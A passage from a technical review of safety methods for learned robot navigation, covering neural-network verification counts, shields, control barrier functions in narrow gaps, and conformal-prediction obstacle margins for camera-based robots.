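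The numbers are also valid only if nobody chose the policy because of its collision-free record. Among 250 policies that each collide in 3% of runs, about twelve would by luck complete 100 trials without a collision. If the researchers used the same trials to pick their five best policies, the collision-free records are even weaker evidence.

### Counting the inputs that go wrong

Marabou, by contrast, shows that a dangerous input exists, but not how many there are or where they are. A robot needs to know their locations to run its shield selectively.

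Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the counting version of the task, which is to find how many inputs in the precondition violate a property. Dividing this number by the total number of inputs gives the violation rate from the tissue-retraction study. For an exact count, they use a verifier to check whether a region contains any violations and whether it contains any safe inputs. If it contains both, they cut the region in half and check each half the same way. Otherwise the region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the search there ends.

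The toy policy from the introduction shows why this can take so long. It steers towards a nearby wall on 1/190 of the box of inputs, and those inputs form a thin triangle in one corner. Halving the range of x₂ six times clears 63/64 of the box. After that, both halves contain part of the triangle. Rectangles can't match its sloping edge exactly, so the cuts continue along the edge until they reach the smallest difference the computer can represent.

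The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting the range of each of Particle World's eight inputs into ten gives 100 million boxes, and two one-second queries per box would take over six years on one processor. The halving method avoids many of these queries by leaving uniform regions whole, but no known method avoids the exponential growth in general. Finding a single violation is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Most researchers expect this to be harder than finding one violation.

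They therefore also offer an estimate. Their program repeatedly splits the region into two parts that should contain about the same number of violations, and keeps one at random. Once the remaining piece is small enough, the program counts its violations exactly and scales the count up to the whole region. This gives a lower bound on the violation rate, which holds with a chosen confidence.

### What a sample of inputs guarantees

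A count of violations still doesn't show where they are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe, a faster method that lists safe regions. It runs the network on n random inputs from a region and labels the region safe if all the outputs are safe, or unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it splits the region, down to a minimum size ε.

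If every sampled input is safe, then with confidence α at least a fraction R of the region is safe, where

1 − Rⁿ = α.

This is the same formula as for clean trials, with inputs in place of runs and R = 1 − p. If all 100 samples are safe, then at least 97% of the region is safe at 95% confidence, and if all 3,000 are safe, the bound rises to 99.9%. Finding the toy policy's bad corner with 95% probability would take about 570 samples.

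The guarantee allows a small part of the region to be unsafe. As with the violation rate, the robot may visit that part often. Splitting also gives unsafe regions many chances to pass. Among 1,000 regions whose unsafe share is exactly at the limit, about 50 would pass at 95% confidence.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, look for such regions with a collection of randomised decision trees, again with a guarantee that holds only with high confidence. (The next case uses enumerated regions in another way, to build barrier functions.)

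### From samples to proof

Corsi and colleagues use sampling to find regions that are worth the much greater effort of a proof. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the space of possible inputs into boxes.
2. Sample each box with ε-ProVe to estimate whether it is safe.
3. Ask Marabou to prove that each apparently safe box really is safe, and relabel it as unsafe if there is a counterexample.
4. Cluster the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones.
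5. Run the shield only when the current input lies in one of these larger boxes.

The clustering is necessary because there were about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average in Particle World, and searching them all at every step could take as long as running the shield. A larger box may include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than it needs to. (Corsi and colleagues also tried to compress the boxes into a logical formula. They left this out of the timed tests because it was slightly slower.)

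Splitting and sampling took 4 to 8 minutes per policy, and the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors. Each query had a three-hour limit, so none can have timed out, and no box counted as safe merely because Marabou returned no result.

The proofs may still miss some unsafe inputs. Corsi and colleagues write that they typically counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a set margin, as in the Turtlebot study, so a "safe" box, where the shield is off, could contain inputs on which the robot drives into a wall. If the margin applied to the queries behind these proofs, they should be repeated without it.

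### How much computing time it saves

The table shows the results for the five Particle World policies. The computing times are multiples of the time for a run without a shield.

| Policy | Collisions, no shield | Actions overridden, full shield | Time, full shield | Steps with guided shield on | Time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33% | 9.6% | 40.0× | 28.6% | 14.1× |
| 66 | 0.21% | 5.6% | 32.5× | 32.4% | 13.1× |
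| 239 | 0.27% | 5.3% | 36.3× | 44.5% | 21.5× |
| 251 | 0.41% | 11.0% | 31.1× | 37.6% | 13.2× |
| 258 | 0.62% | 10.9% | 35.5× | 33.8% | 13.9× |

The guided shield ran on about a third of steps, three to eight times as often as the full shield had to override an action. Smaller unsafe boxes could therefore save more time, but there would be more of them to search. For policy 12, running the shield on 28.6% of steps should take about 1 + 0.286 × 39 ≈ 12 times as long as the network alone. It actually took 14 times as long, and searching the boxes probably accounts for most of the difference.

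Even the full shield may be fast enough for a real robot. The network needs fewer than 500 multiplications per decision, which a laptop can do in much less than a millisecond. A robot that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, so a shield that takes forty times as long as the network would still easily be fast enough.

The high multiples also depend on the size of the shield. Particle World has four collision rules, but the researchers encoded 1,000 formulas. They state that this number changes the absolute overhead but not the relative saving. That can't be true of a very small shield, because searching the boxes takes the same time however fast the shield is. With only the four rules, running the shield at every step and skipping the proofs might be quicker.

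The second test is closer to a real robot. It uses seven laser beams and a target direction, like the Turtlebot, but the robot can drive and turn at the same time. Running with the full shield took 4.4 to 4.8 times as long as running without a shield. With the guided shield, three policies took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, because the shield was on for less than 4% of steps. The other two policies had the shield on for more than half of the steps and took about 3.5 times as long.

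However, the researchers skipped the proofs in this test to save time, so the safe regions have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee. Like the Turtlebot, this robot can miss an obstacle between two beams, and the shield would miss it too.

A full shield works with any policy, even one that is still learning, because the elimination uses only the specification and the model. But the guided version's safe boxes apply only to one particular network, so any further training requires repeating the hours of proof.

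### When the shield itself is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends first on a correct model of what each action does. For Alshiekh and colleagues, the model doesn't have to be exact, but it must include everything the real system could do. Suppose an obstacle is 0.045 units away and the shield permits a step of 0.044. If the wheels carry the robot 10% farther than the model predicts, it moves 0.048 and hits the obstacle. A model that allows for the extra 10% would prevent this collision but would also block some safe steps. In a narrow corridor, those may be the only steps that let the robot pass.

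The shield also needs accurate observations. If it relied on the hallway car's laser, it would let the car drive into a wall that the laser had missed because of a reflection. The network and the shield would fail together, so the shield protects against this kind of fault only if it has another sensor.

Finally, the robot must start in the safe set, which may be empty. The simulated endoscope capsule can't stop, and at its stated turning speed it can't turn round inside the colon. Elimination would therefore remove every state, and no shield could enforce "never touch the wall". An endoscope shield would need a stop action, a specification that permits gentle contact, or both.

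### Shields that allow a small risk

Requiring certainty can rule out every useful action, so newer shields limit the probability of a violation instead. Goodall and colleagues describe one that gives the robot a risk budget for the whole run. For each state, a program computes the lowest probability of eventual collision any policy could achieve. The shield permits an action if the average of these probabilities over the possible next states is within the remaining budget.

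Suppose the budget is 1% and the robot comes to a narrow gap. It has a 90% chance of getting through cleanly and a 10% chance of ending up at an angle from which even the best driving leads to a collision 5% of the time. The risk of trying is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, so the shield permits it, whereas a shield that requires certainty would block it. The unused 0.5% carries over. If the robot gets through cleanly, its budget becomes 0.5%. If it ends up at an angle, the budget rises to 5.5%, because 5% of risk is already unavoidable. The probability-weighted average of the two budgets is still 1%.

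*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a shield for such limits on the probability of entering a forbidden state. The budget calculation above still requires the probability of each outcome, and several methods are designed to learn this instead. In *ProSh* (2025), a learned critic estimates the risk, so the method needs no model. The guarantee then depends on the critic's accuracy, a particular concern early in training, and the theory covers only environments where each action has only one possible outcome.

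*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the robot explores and computes the shield from the estimates. This requires deciding when to recompute the shield and how much exploration to allow. Those decisions are difficult because, by the formula for clean trials, a robot that has driven 100 steps without slipping could still slip on up to 3% of steps. An early shield therefore has to be very cautious or it will be unreliable.

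Some shields avoid needing a complete model by looking only one or a few steps ahead, which brings back the problem of the dead-end corridor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the check to a whole sequence of actions, such as driving to the end of a corridor. A critic learns from one-step risk signals to estimate the probability that the robot will finish the sequence safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with step-by-step shielding, and the robot performed its task equally well.

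## Passing through narrow gaps: barrier functions that correct a learned policy without blocking the way

The shields in the previous section replace an unsafe action with a safe one from a short list. A robot whose speed and direction vary continuously can make a smaller correction, such as slowing from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s on the same course. Control barrier functions are a standard way to compute that correction, but they can also keep the robot out of a gap it would fit through.

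### A speed limit that tightens near the wall

A control barrier function h is a function of the robot's state that is non-negative where the robot is safe. The survey by Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the condition that a command must meet. In its simplest form, with a constant gain α, it is

ḣ ≥ −αh,

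where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The robot may approach danger, but ever more slowly as h shrinks.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall, so that h = distance − 0.3 m, and the gain is 1 per second. At 0.5 m from the wall, h is 0.2 m and the robot may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. If it always approaches at the limit, h falls to 0.074 m after one second and 0.027 m after two, but never reaches zero.

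A safety filter applies this condition to whatever command the policy proposes. It solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh,

where u is the corrected command. For most robot models ḣ is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time. With one constraint there is even an explicit answer. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds just enough velocity in the direction in which h increases. For a command of 0.5 m/s at 45° to the wall, the part towards the wall drops from 0.35 to 0.2 m/s and the part along the wall stays the same.

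The gain α must match how hard the robot can brake. A robot that approaches at the limit v = αh must slow down at a rate of αv. With a gain of 1 and a speed of 0.2 m/s, it must brake at only 0.2 m/s². With a gain of 10, the filter would allow 2 m/s at the same distance and then require braking at 20 m/s². A robot that can brake at no more than 1 m/s² can follow the limit only at speeds up to 1/α m/s.

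To be a control barrier function, a function such as distance − 0.3 m must also leave some permitted command that meets the condition in every safe state, which makes the safe states a control-invariant set. This function fails that test for the hallway car because the throttle is fixed. If the car faces a wall from 0.3 m away, no steering angle keeps it from getting closer. Elimination finds a control-invariant set by going through a list of states, while a barrier function describes one with a formula. Guerrier and colleagues note that finding a suitable formula is difficult and usually requires a model of the robot, and that the designer rarely knows how large the safe set could have been.

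### A quadruped at a half-blocked door

Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, ran a barrier filter on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in underground corridors. The proposed commands came from a simple rule that drives the robot towards the next inspection point, but the filter would work the same way with a learned policy because it uses only the command and the laser readings.

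The usual barrier function keeps the robot's centre at least a fixed distance from every point the laser detects. The team set this distance to 0.8 m and sent the robot towards a gap between a door and a misplaced obstacle. The 0.8 m circles around the points on the two sides overlapped, leaving no permitted path through the gap. The robot stopped in front of it, with the policy's proposed velocity pointing forwards and the filtered velocity pointing back.

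The alternative is to draw the safety zone around the robot. Spot is longer than it is wide, so the team used an ellipse with half-axes of 0.9 m along the body and 0.45 m across it. For a laser point x metres ahead of the robot's centre and y metres to the side, the constraint is

(x/0.9)² + (y/0.45)² ≥ 1.

With this constraint, the robot passed through the gap. The paper shows only one run of each kind. It doesn't give the gap's width, but the gap must have been less than 1.6 m wide for the circles to meet, and at least 0.9 m wide if the ellipse stayed clear.

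The table compares the widths that different zones need between two long parallel walls. An ellipse turned by an angle φ from the corridor's direction needs a width of 2√(0.9² sin²φ + 0.45² cos²φ).

| Safety zone | Width needed |
|---|---|
| Circle of 0.8 m, as tested | 1.60 m |
| Circle that encloses the ellipse | 1.80 m |
| Ellipse, aligned with the corridor | 0.90 m |
| Ellipse, turned by 20° | 1.05 m |
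| Ellipse, turned by 45° | 1.42 m |
| Ellipse, turned by 90° | 1.80 m |

The ellipse therefore halves the width compared with an enclosing circle, but only while the robot is aligned with the corridor. In a corridor 1 m wide, the robot's heading can be at most 16° off the corridor's direction. The filter accounts for the robot's rotation when it computes a safe velocity but doesn't correct it, so another part of the software has to keep the robot straight. But the inspection planner's equations turn the robot to face the nearest surface, which in a corridor is a side wall.

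The gap also has to be somewhat wider than the ellipse. A laser scan can give more than a thousand constraints, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues merge them into a single smooth function that is never larger than the smallest of them. This lets the optimisation run in less than 12 microseconds on average, but the merged function is stricter than any one constraint. With the published settings, if ten laser points are equally close and the others contribute nothing, an aligned robot needs a gap about 1.01 m wide. With a hundred such points, the gap must be 1.13 m wide.

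In another trial, the robot's estimate of its own position suddenly jumped by more than 100 m because one stretch of tunnel looked like another. The proposed command then pointed into a wall. The filter uses distances measured from the robot and needs no map, so it still turned the robot away. But the barrier value briefly became negative, meaning a laser point had entered the ellipse. The robot had left the safe set despite the theoretical guarantee, and it avoided a collision because the ellipse is larger than its body.

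### Places where the robot comes to rest

The robot at the door was deadlocked, which happens wherever the filter's correction exactly cancels the policy's command. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes how a filter can create such resting points even when the original controller would always reach its goal. Some are harmless: if a single round pillar stands exactly between the robot and its goal, the robot may stop in front of the pillar, but a small push to either side frees it. Two overlapping circular obstacles, however, form a pocket, and a robot pushed sideways slides back in. Chen, Mestres and colleagues adjust the controller and the filter together to remove such traps, so far for linear systems in simulation.

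Better barrier shapes reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In *Control Barrier Functions with Audio Risk Awareness for Robot Safe Navigation* (2026), a study of robots on construction sites, a robot reached its goal in 7 of 15 trials with circular barriers and 11 of 15 with elliptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Without any filter, it reached the goal every time, but only by entering the forbidden zones. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ellipse with a polygon that matches the robot's outline. The controller plans several steps ahead and keeps the polygon inside the free space around it. It ran at ten updates a second on a physical robot.

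Even with an exact outline, the filter can cause deadlock. According to *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026), a robot that can't move sideways may turn until one of its flat sides is parallel to an obstacle's edge. Any small turn would then reduce its clearance, so the filter holds it at that angle. If it is facing the obstacle, it creeps forward and stalls.

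### SEA-Nav: a barrier inside the training loop

Adding a filter after training causes another difficulty, because the policy learned from the results of its own commands and the robot now carries out different ones. The robot may creep along a wall at a speed it never experienced in training, or the policy may repeat a blocked command indefinitely because it never learned to try something else.

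In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this mismatch by making the filter part of the network. Their policy for a Unitree Go2, a smaller quadruped, receives 41 laser distances and outputs a velocity and a gain α. A barrier layer corrects the velocity before the simulated robot carries it out. The layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the network would alter the corrected command. A term in the objective penalises the size of the correction, which encourages the policy to output commands that need none. Training took about an hour on one graphics card.

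The layer merges the 41 constraints smoothly to keep the robot from oscillating in corridors. If the layer considered only the nearest wall, it would push a robot 0.50 m from the left wall and 0.51 m from the right wall to the right, then push it back to the left a centimetre later. Merging blends the two directions, but they cancel midway between the walls. The correction formula would then divide by zero, so Chen and colleagues add a constant, the damping term, to the denominator.

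This constant, set to 1, weakens the filter considerably. It is added to the squared length of an average of unit vectors, which can't exceed 1, so the layer removes at most half of the excess speed. Suppose the gain is 1 and the policy proposes 1 m/s towards a wall 0.5 m away. With a required clearance of 0.2 m, an exact filter would allow 0.3 m/s, while the damped one allows at least 0.65 m/s.

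The layer does almost nothing in a narrow passage. Suppose the robot is on the centre line of a straight corridor 0.6 m wide, the width of the narrowest passage in the physical tests. Every laser distance exceeds the required clearance by at least 10 cm, but merging so many similar readings gives a barrier value of about −0.2 m. With a gain of 1, an exact filter would make the robot reverse at more than 2 m/s, whereas the damped layer reduces a forward speed of 1.2 m/s by only about 2 cm/s. The robot can get through because the layer barely enforces its constraint there and leaves the trained policy to avoid the walls. Chen and colleagues state that the layer "does not provide a certified safety guarantee" and describe it as a bias that helps the policy learn.

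The barrier layer does seem to help as a training aid. In the hardest simulated rooms, the full method succeeded in 90% of trials and collided in 5%. Without the barrier layer, success fell to 74% and collisions rose to 12%. Removing only the component that keeps commands smooth and within the robot's limits had a larger effect, with 57% success and 18% collisions. None of these variants adds the same filter only after training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mismatch.

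On the physical Go2, which is 0.31 m wide, SEA-Nav reached the goal in 39 of 40 trials over four courses and touched something in 5. The robot's built-in navigation, which maps the area first, had no collisions in the 30 trials without a moving pedestrian, compared with three for SEA-Nav. But it moved at 0.3 to 0.5 m/s, while SEA-Nav averaged 1.2 to 1.6 m/s.

### The same method on other layouts

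Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, compared SEA-Nav with their own method, also on a Go2. They trained both on one set of obstacle layouts, then tested them on layouts that differed more and more from that set and had narrower passages. The table gives success rates in percent. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here without a filter.

| Method | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
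|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| SEA-Nav | 93.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

Researchers who propose a competing method have less reason to tune the older one well, so SEA-Nav might do better if its developers tuned it. SEA-Nav was also more than twice as fast as SAFTER in the runs it completed on the first new layout. Still, a fall from 94% to zero is hard to reconcile with a barrier that enforces clearance wherever the robot goes. On the training layouts, turning off SEA-Nav's filter reduced success only from 91.2% to 89.7%, which fits the calculation above that the filter has little effect.

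SAFTER provides more direct evidence on the mismatch. Cinun and Hu trained a version in which the filter corrected every command as usual, but the learning algorithm computed its updates as though the correction didn't depend on the policy's command. The success rate fell from 88.6% to 41.6% on the medium shift and from 61.4% to 6.2% on the large one. In this system, the policy therefore has to learn how the filter changes its commands, not just train with the filter present.

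### Barriers built from a policy's failures

The filters described so far treat every obstacle alike, regardless of how the policy behaves near it. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) base the filter on where the policy fails. They record the situations in which it collided during training, then use ε-ProVe, the sampling method from the guided shield, to find the regions of nearby inputs where the trained network still acts unsafely. They exclude these regions and use the rest as the safe set for a barrier function.

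Their Proposition 1 states that this remainder is a valid safe set. They argue that each neighbourhood is compact (closed and bounded), each unsafe region is closed, and removing closed sets from a compact set leaves a compact set. The last step is false. For example, removing [0.4, 0.5] from [0, 1] leaves the numbers from 0 up to but not including 0.4, and those above 0.5 up to 1. The sequence 0.39, 0.399, 0.3999, ... stays inside this set, but its limit, 0.4, lies outside, so the set is not closed and therefore not compact.

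That error is easy to fix by adding the boundary points back. The larger problem is that compactness doesn't make a set control-invariant. Suppose the numbers are positions in metres, and a boat at 0.39 m moves towards the unsafe region at 0.5 m/s. If it can brake at 1 m/s², it needs 0.125 m to stop, so it will enter the region whatever command it receives, even though the set [0, 0.4] is compact. A proof of invariance has to use the boat's equations of motion, which are missing from the argument.

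Taking the union of the safe pieces can also restore inputs that the method has removed, because each neighbourhood has its own safety property. For example, one property may forbid turning left, while the property of an overlapping neighbourhood forbids driving forward. If the policy turns left on an input in the overlap, that input is unsafe under the first property but safe under the second, so the union includes it.

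The barrier the robot uses is much simpler than this set. It is the squared distance to a detected obstacle minus the square of a safe distance, and the enumerated regions affect only the safe distance. As printed, the safe distance is the larger of a fixed threshold and the squared distance to the centre of an unsafe region. This is presumably a misprint, because a robot 2 m from such a region would have to stay 4 m from every obstacle, while a robot closer to the region could go nearer to obstacles. The constraint for the Turtlebot also contains a term for turning, although turning on the spot doesn't change the distance from the robot's centre to an obstacle. The term would be correct for a point 1 m in front of the robot. Because of this term, the filter may turn the robot to avoid an obstacle when the robot needs to brake.

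Marzari and colleagues applied the filter to policies trained with PPO plus a collision penalty and to policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian, for a simulated Turtlebot and a simulated boat. With the filter, they report no collisions in 100 test trajectories and higher success rates for every policy. In a physical room, a Turtlebot trained with PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 72.7% of runs and collided in 24.9% without the filter, and succeeded in all ten runs with it.

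These results are measurements, so they don't depend on Proposition 1. By the formula for clean trials, 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%, and ten such runs with a rate of up to 26%. The ten physical runs alone are barely enough to suggest an improvement, because a robot that collides in 24.9% of runs would complete ten without a collision about 6% of the time. The simulated runs are stronger evidence that the filter prevents collisions in these two environments.

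The results don't show that the enumerated regions contributed anything. A Turtlebot can stop almost at once, and standing still never reduces its distance to a fixed obstacle, so an ordinary barrier with a constant safe distance is already valid for it. Testing the same filter with and without the regions would show whether they contribute.

### Two walls and no permitted command

A filter can correct a command only if some command satisfies every constraint. A robot that can move in any direction can always satisfy the constraint from a single wall by backing away, but between two walls, backing away from one brings it closer to the other.

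Let the corridor have width w, let the robot's centre be a distance y from the left wall, and let r be the clearance the centre needs on each side. The barriers are y − r and w − y − r. If s is the robot's sideways speed, positive to the right, the two conditions are

s ≥ −α(y − r) and s ≤ α(w − y − r).

A speed that satisfies both conditions exists if and only if w ≥ 2r. For example, if r is 0.3 m and the corridor is 0.5 m wide, a robot on the centre line has to move right at 0.05 m/s or more to satisfy one condition and left at 0.05 m/s or more for the other.

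A robot that fits through a gap may still have no permitted command, because errors use up the spare width. In a corridor 0.7 m wide, the robot above has 10 cm to spare. If the laser reads 6 cm short on both sides, no command can satisfy both conditions. If the robot's feet may slip sideways at up to 0.1 m/s, each condition must allow for the slip, and with a gain of 1 the corridor must be at least 0.8 m wide. Turning can cause the same problem for Spot, because no sideways movement helps once its ellipse no longer fits between the walls.

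*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity, like the two walls here, always leave a permitted command. Limits on speed and acceleration make this harder to guarantee. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) shows that when commands are bounded, barriers that are each valid alone can together leave no permitted command. A permitted command always exists if the states that satisfy all the barriers form a viability domain, also called a control-invariant set. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) describes this condition as difficult to check in general.

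The conflict remains even if the constraints are merged into one function. At the centre of a straight corridor, the merged function doesn't increase in any direction, so if its value is already too low, no velocity can raise it.

### Stopping, and getting out again

When no command satisfies the constraints, the natural fallback is to brake. Near fixed obstacles this is safe if the robot still has room to stop, so the filter should check for that room in advance. At every step, SAFTER simulates four seconds of braking and checks the robot's predicted position at 20 moments against 120 laser points, which gives 2,400 conditions. It permits a command only if braking afterwards would still bring the robot to a safe stop. The safety theorem assumes that such a command exists whenever one is needed. It also treats time as continuous, whereas the real controller makes ten decisions a second.

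Planning for a safe stop can rule out narrow gaps. Cinun and Hu draw an ellipse around the robot and add 0.6 m to each half-axis for the end of braking. Every laser point must then lie outside the enlarged ellipse. Its half-width is 0.99 m, so an aligned robot needs about 2 m between walls to satisfy the condition, more than six times the width of the Go2. The robot may pass through narrower gaps in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

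A robot that stops in a dead end still has to get out. If it can turn on the spot, it may just turn round, but a car-like robot has to combine forward and reverse moves, some of which temporarily take it away from the exit. A barrier filter won't find such a sequence, because it only looks for the smallest change to the current command. SEA-Nav, which has a penalty for getting stuck and a memory of ten recent observations, still tends to get trapped in dead ends and complex mazes.

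Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy specifically to escape narrow dead ends. They built each simulated dead end around a manoeuvre that a small car could carry out, so every one had a way out. The policy escaped from more of them than conventional planners did and used fewer manoeuvres. It still failed in the tightest ones, where the laser readings on the two sides are almost the same and the car may commit to the wrong turn too early.

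## Robots that steer by camera: what can be guaranteed when perception is learned

The barrier filters for narrow gaps use distances measured by laser. A robot with only a camera must get them from a neural network that interprets the image, and a proof about its steering does little to ensure safety if that network misses a wall. Researchers have tried measuring the network's errors in sample rooms and enlarging every obstacle to allow for them, proving that a controller is safe on every image a second network can generate, and computing a safety filter inside a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings. Of the studies below, only the one that enlarges obstacles bounds the chance of a collision in a room the robot has never visited, and the enlargement it used would block an ordinary doorway.

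### No formula for a camera image

For the hallway car, a formula gave every laser reading from the car's position and heading. A camera image also depends on the lighting, the paint, dust on the lens and objects on the floor. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method exists for modelling the range of images a robot might meet in the real world. Without such a method, nobody can write down the precondition of a safety property. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, for which the precondition would have to define every combination of pixels that looks like a runway.

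The size of the input makes this worse. The aircraft's controller receives images of only 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half once gives 2¹²⁸ boxes to check, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Many proofs about image networks start from one photograph and let every pixel vary a little. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the proof allows each pixel to change by up to 0.02. This covers electronic noise, but not a shadow that darkens part of the floor from 0.6 to 0.3, a change fifteen times larger than the proof allows. Glare, dust and a film of fluid also change large areas at once.

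A small change in the pixels can also correspond to a large change in the situation. A camera facing a bare white wall may record almost the same picture from 0.3 m as from 3 m, although the robot should stop in the first case and can drive on in the second. A proof that the controller responds the same way to both pictures would therefore show that it responds wrongly to one of them.

### The 191st smallest error

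Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, measure how wrong the perception network is instead of describing images. They use a Unitree Go1, a quadruped with a depth camera. A pre-trained network called 3DETR finds objects in the camera's data and draws a box around each. The camera measures distance directly, which makes detection easier than it would be from a plain colour image. The researchers enlarge every box by a fixed margin and pass the result to a conventional planner that keeps the robot in the free space.

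They choose the margin by conformal prediction. In each of N calibration rooms, where the true positions of the obstacles are known, they find the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every visible obstacle. This margin is the room's score. Now add the score of the new room where the robot will work. If all N + 1 rooms come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new room is equally likely to have the smallest score, the second smallest, and so on. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(N + 1), or more if there are ties. Whenever it is, its score can't exceed the k-th smallest calibration score, so

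P(new score ≤ k-th smallest calibration score) ≥ k/(N + 1).

With 200 calibration rooms and a permitted error rate of 5%, k must be at least 0.95 × 201 = 190.95, so the designer sorts the 200 scores, takes the 191st smallest and enlarges every obstacle by that amount. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed. It requires at least 19 rooms, because with fewer, even the largest score is too small to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%.

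The 5% is an average over all the sets of 200 rooms that the designer might have collected. For one particular set, the true error rate may be higher, and there is about a 1% chance that it exceeds 9%. If the designer takes the 197th smallest score instead, the true rate is at least 99% likely to be 5% or less. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to maps with labelled objects, states its guarantee in the average form and explains how to convert it to the stricter one. Dixit and colleagues use the stricter form, with 400 simulated rooms and a permitted error rate of 15%.

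### Why two centimetres became seventy-three

A room's score depends on where the robot stands when it looks at the obstacles. Dixit and colleagues use the worst error over 2,000 sampled positions in each room, which gave a margin of 0.73 m for the physical robot. When they instead averaged over positions, as earlier work had done, the margin was only 0.02 m.

The averaged version fails because the margin affects where the robot goes. A larger margin changes the map, so the planner chooses another route and the robot sees the chairs from positions that were rare in the calibration data. An average over the old positions doesn't apply to the new ones. Using the worst position in each room instead of the average makes the guarantee hold whatever route the planner chooses. But the physical robot also passes between the sampled positions, and the proof doesn't cover errors there.

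Both versions ran in 30 physical rooms with chairs. The averaged version mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The version with the larger margin was safe in 27 of 30 trials (90%), which is consistent with the guaranteed 85%. On their own, these 30 trials are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of 24%.

A guarantee of 85% is low for a robot near people or tissue. It is also a percentage of rooms rather than runs, so in a room that falls in the other 15%, the robot may collide every time.

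### What the margin does to a gap

A robot 0.6 m wide in a gap of 0.9 m has 0.15 m of clearance on each side. If the planner enlarges the obstacles by more than that, the gap on its map becomes too narrow for the robot. With a margin of 0.73 m, this robot would need an opening of at least 0.6 + 2 × 0.73 = 2.06 m. The "narrow paths" in the physical trials were about 1.8 m wide, and the margin left roughly 0.4 m of that width free.

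Dixit and colleagues recover some of this space by combining views. In a room where the guarantee holds, the enlarged boxes cover the obstacles from every sampled position, so a point outside the boxes in even one view must be free. The robot therefore treats as occupied only the area where the boxes from all its views overlap.

How much combining views helps depends on the network's errors. Suppose a chair extends from 0 to 1 m along a line across the room. The network places it 0.5 m too far right from one position and 0.5 m too far left from another. After enlargement, the boxes run from −0.23 to 2.23 m and from −1.23 to 1.23 m. They overlap between −0.23 and 1.23 m, so the margin shrinks from 0.73 m to 0.23 m. But if the network places the chair correctly from both positions, the enlarged boxes coincide and the margin stays at 0.73 m. Combining views opens a gap only where the network's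 errors differ between views, so two correctly detected chairs 0.9 m apart would block the robot permanently because their margins overlap.

A more accurate network would need a smaller margin. The researchers retrained 3DETR on some of their simulated rooms and calibrated it on the rest. The margin was 0.64 m with 200 rooms for each, but rose to 0.93 m with 300 for training and 100 for calibration. Even 0.64 m is more than four times the slack in the 0.9 m gap.

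Another problem in tight spaces is that the camera only measures distances from 1 m to 5 m. Its field of view is 70°, so in the middle of a 0.9 m wide corridor, the side walls enter the picture 0.64 m ahead of the camera, too close for it to measure. The robot has to remember everything closer than 1 m.

### Rooms unlike the calibration rooms

The rank argument holds only if the new room comes from the same source as the calibration rooms. The physical trials did not quite meet this condition, because the simulated calibration rooms held one to five chairs in random positions, while the physical ones held four to eight, some of them arranged to create narrow paths or hide the goal. The trials are good evidence that the method tolerates a moderate change, but the 85% bound doesn't strictly apply to them.

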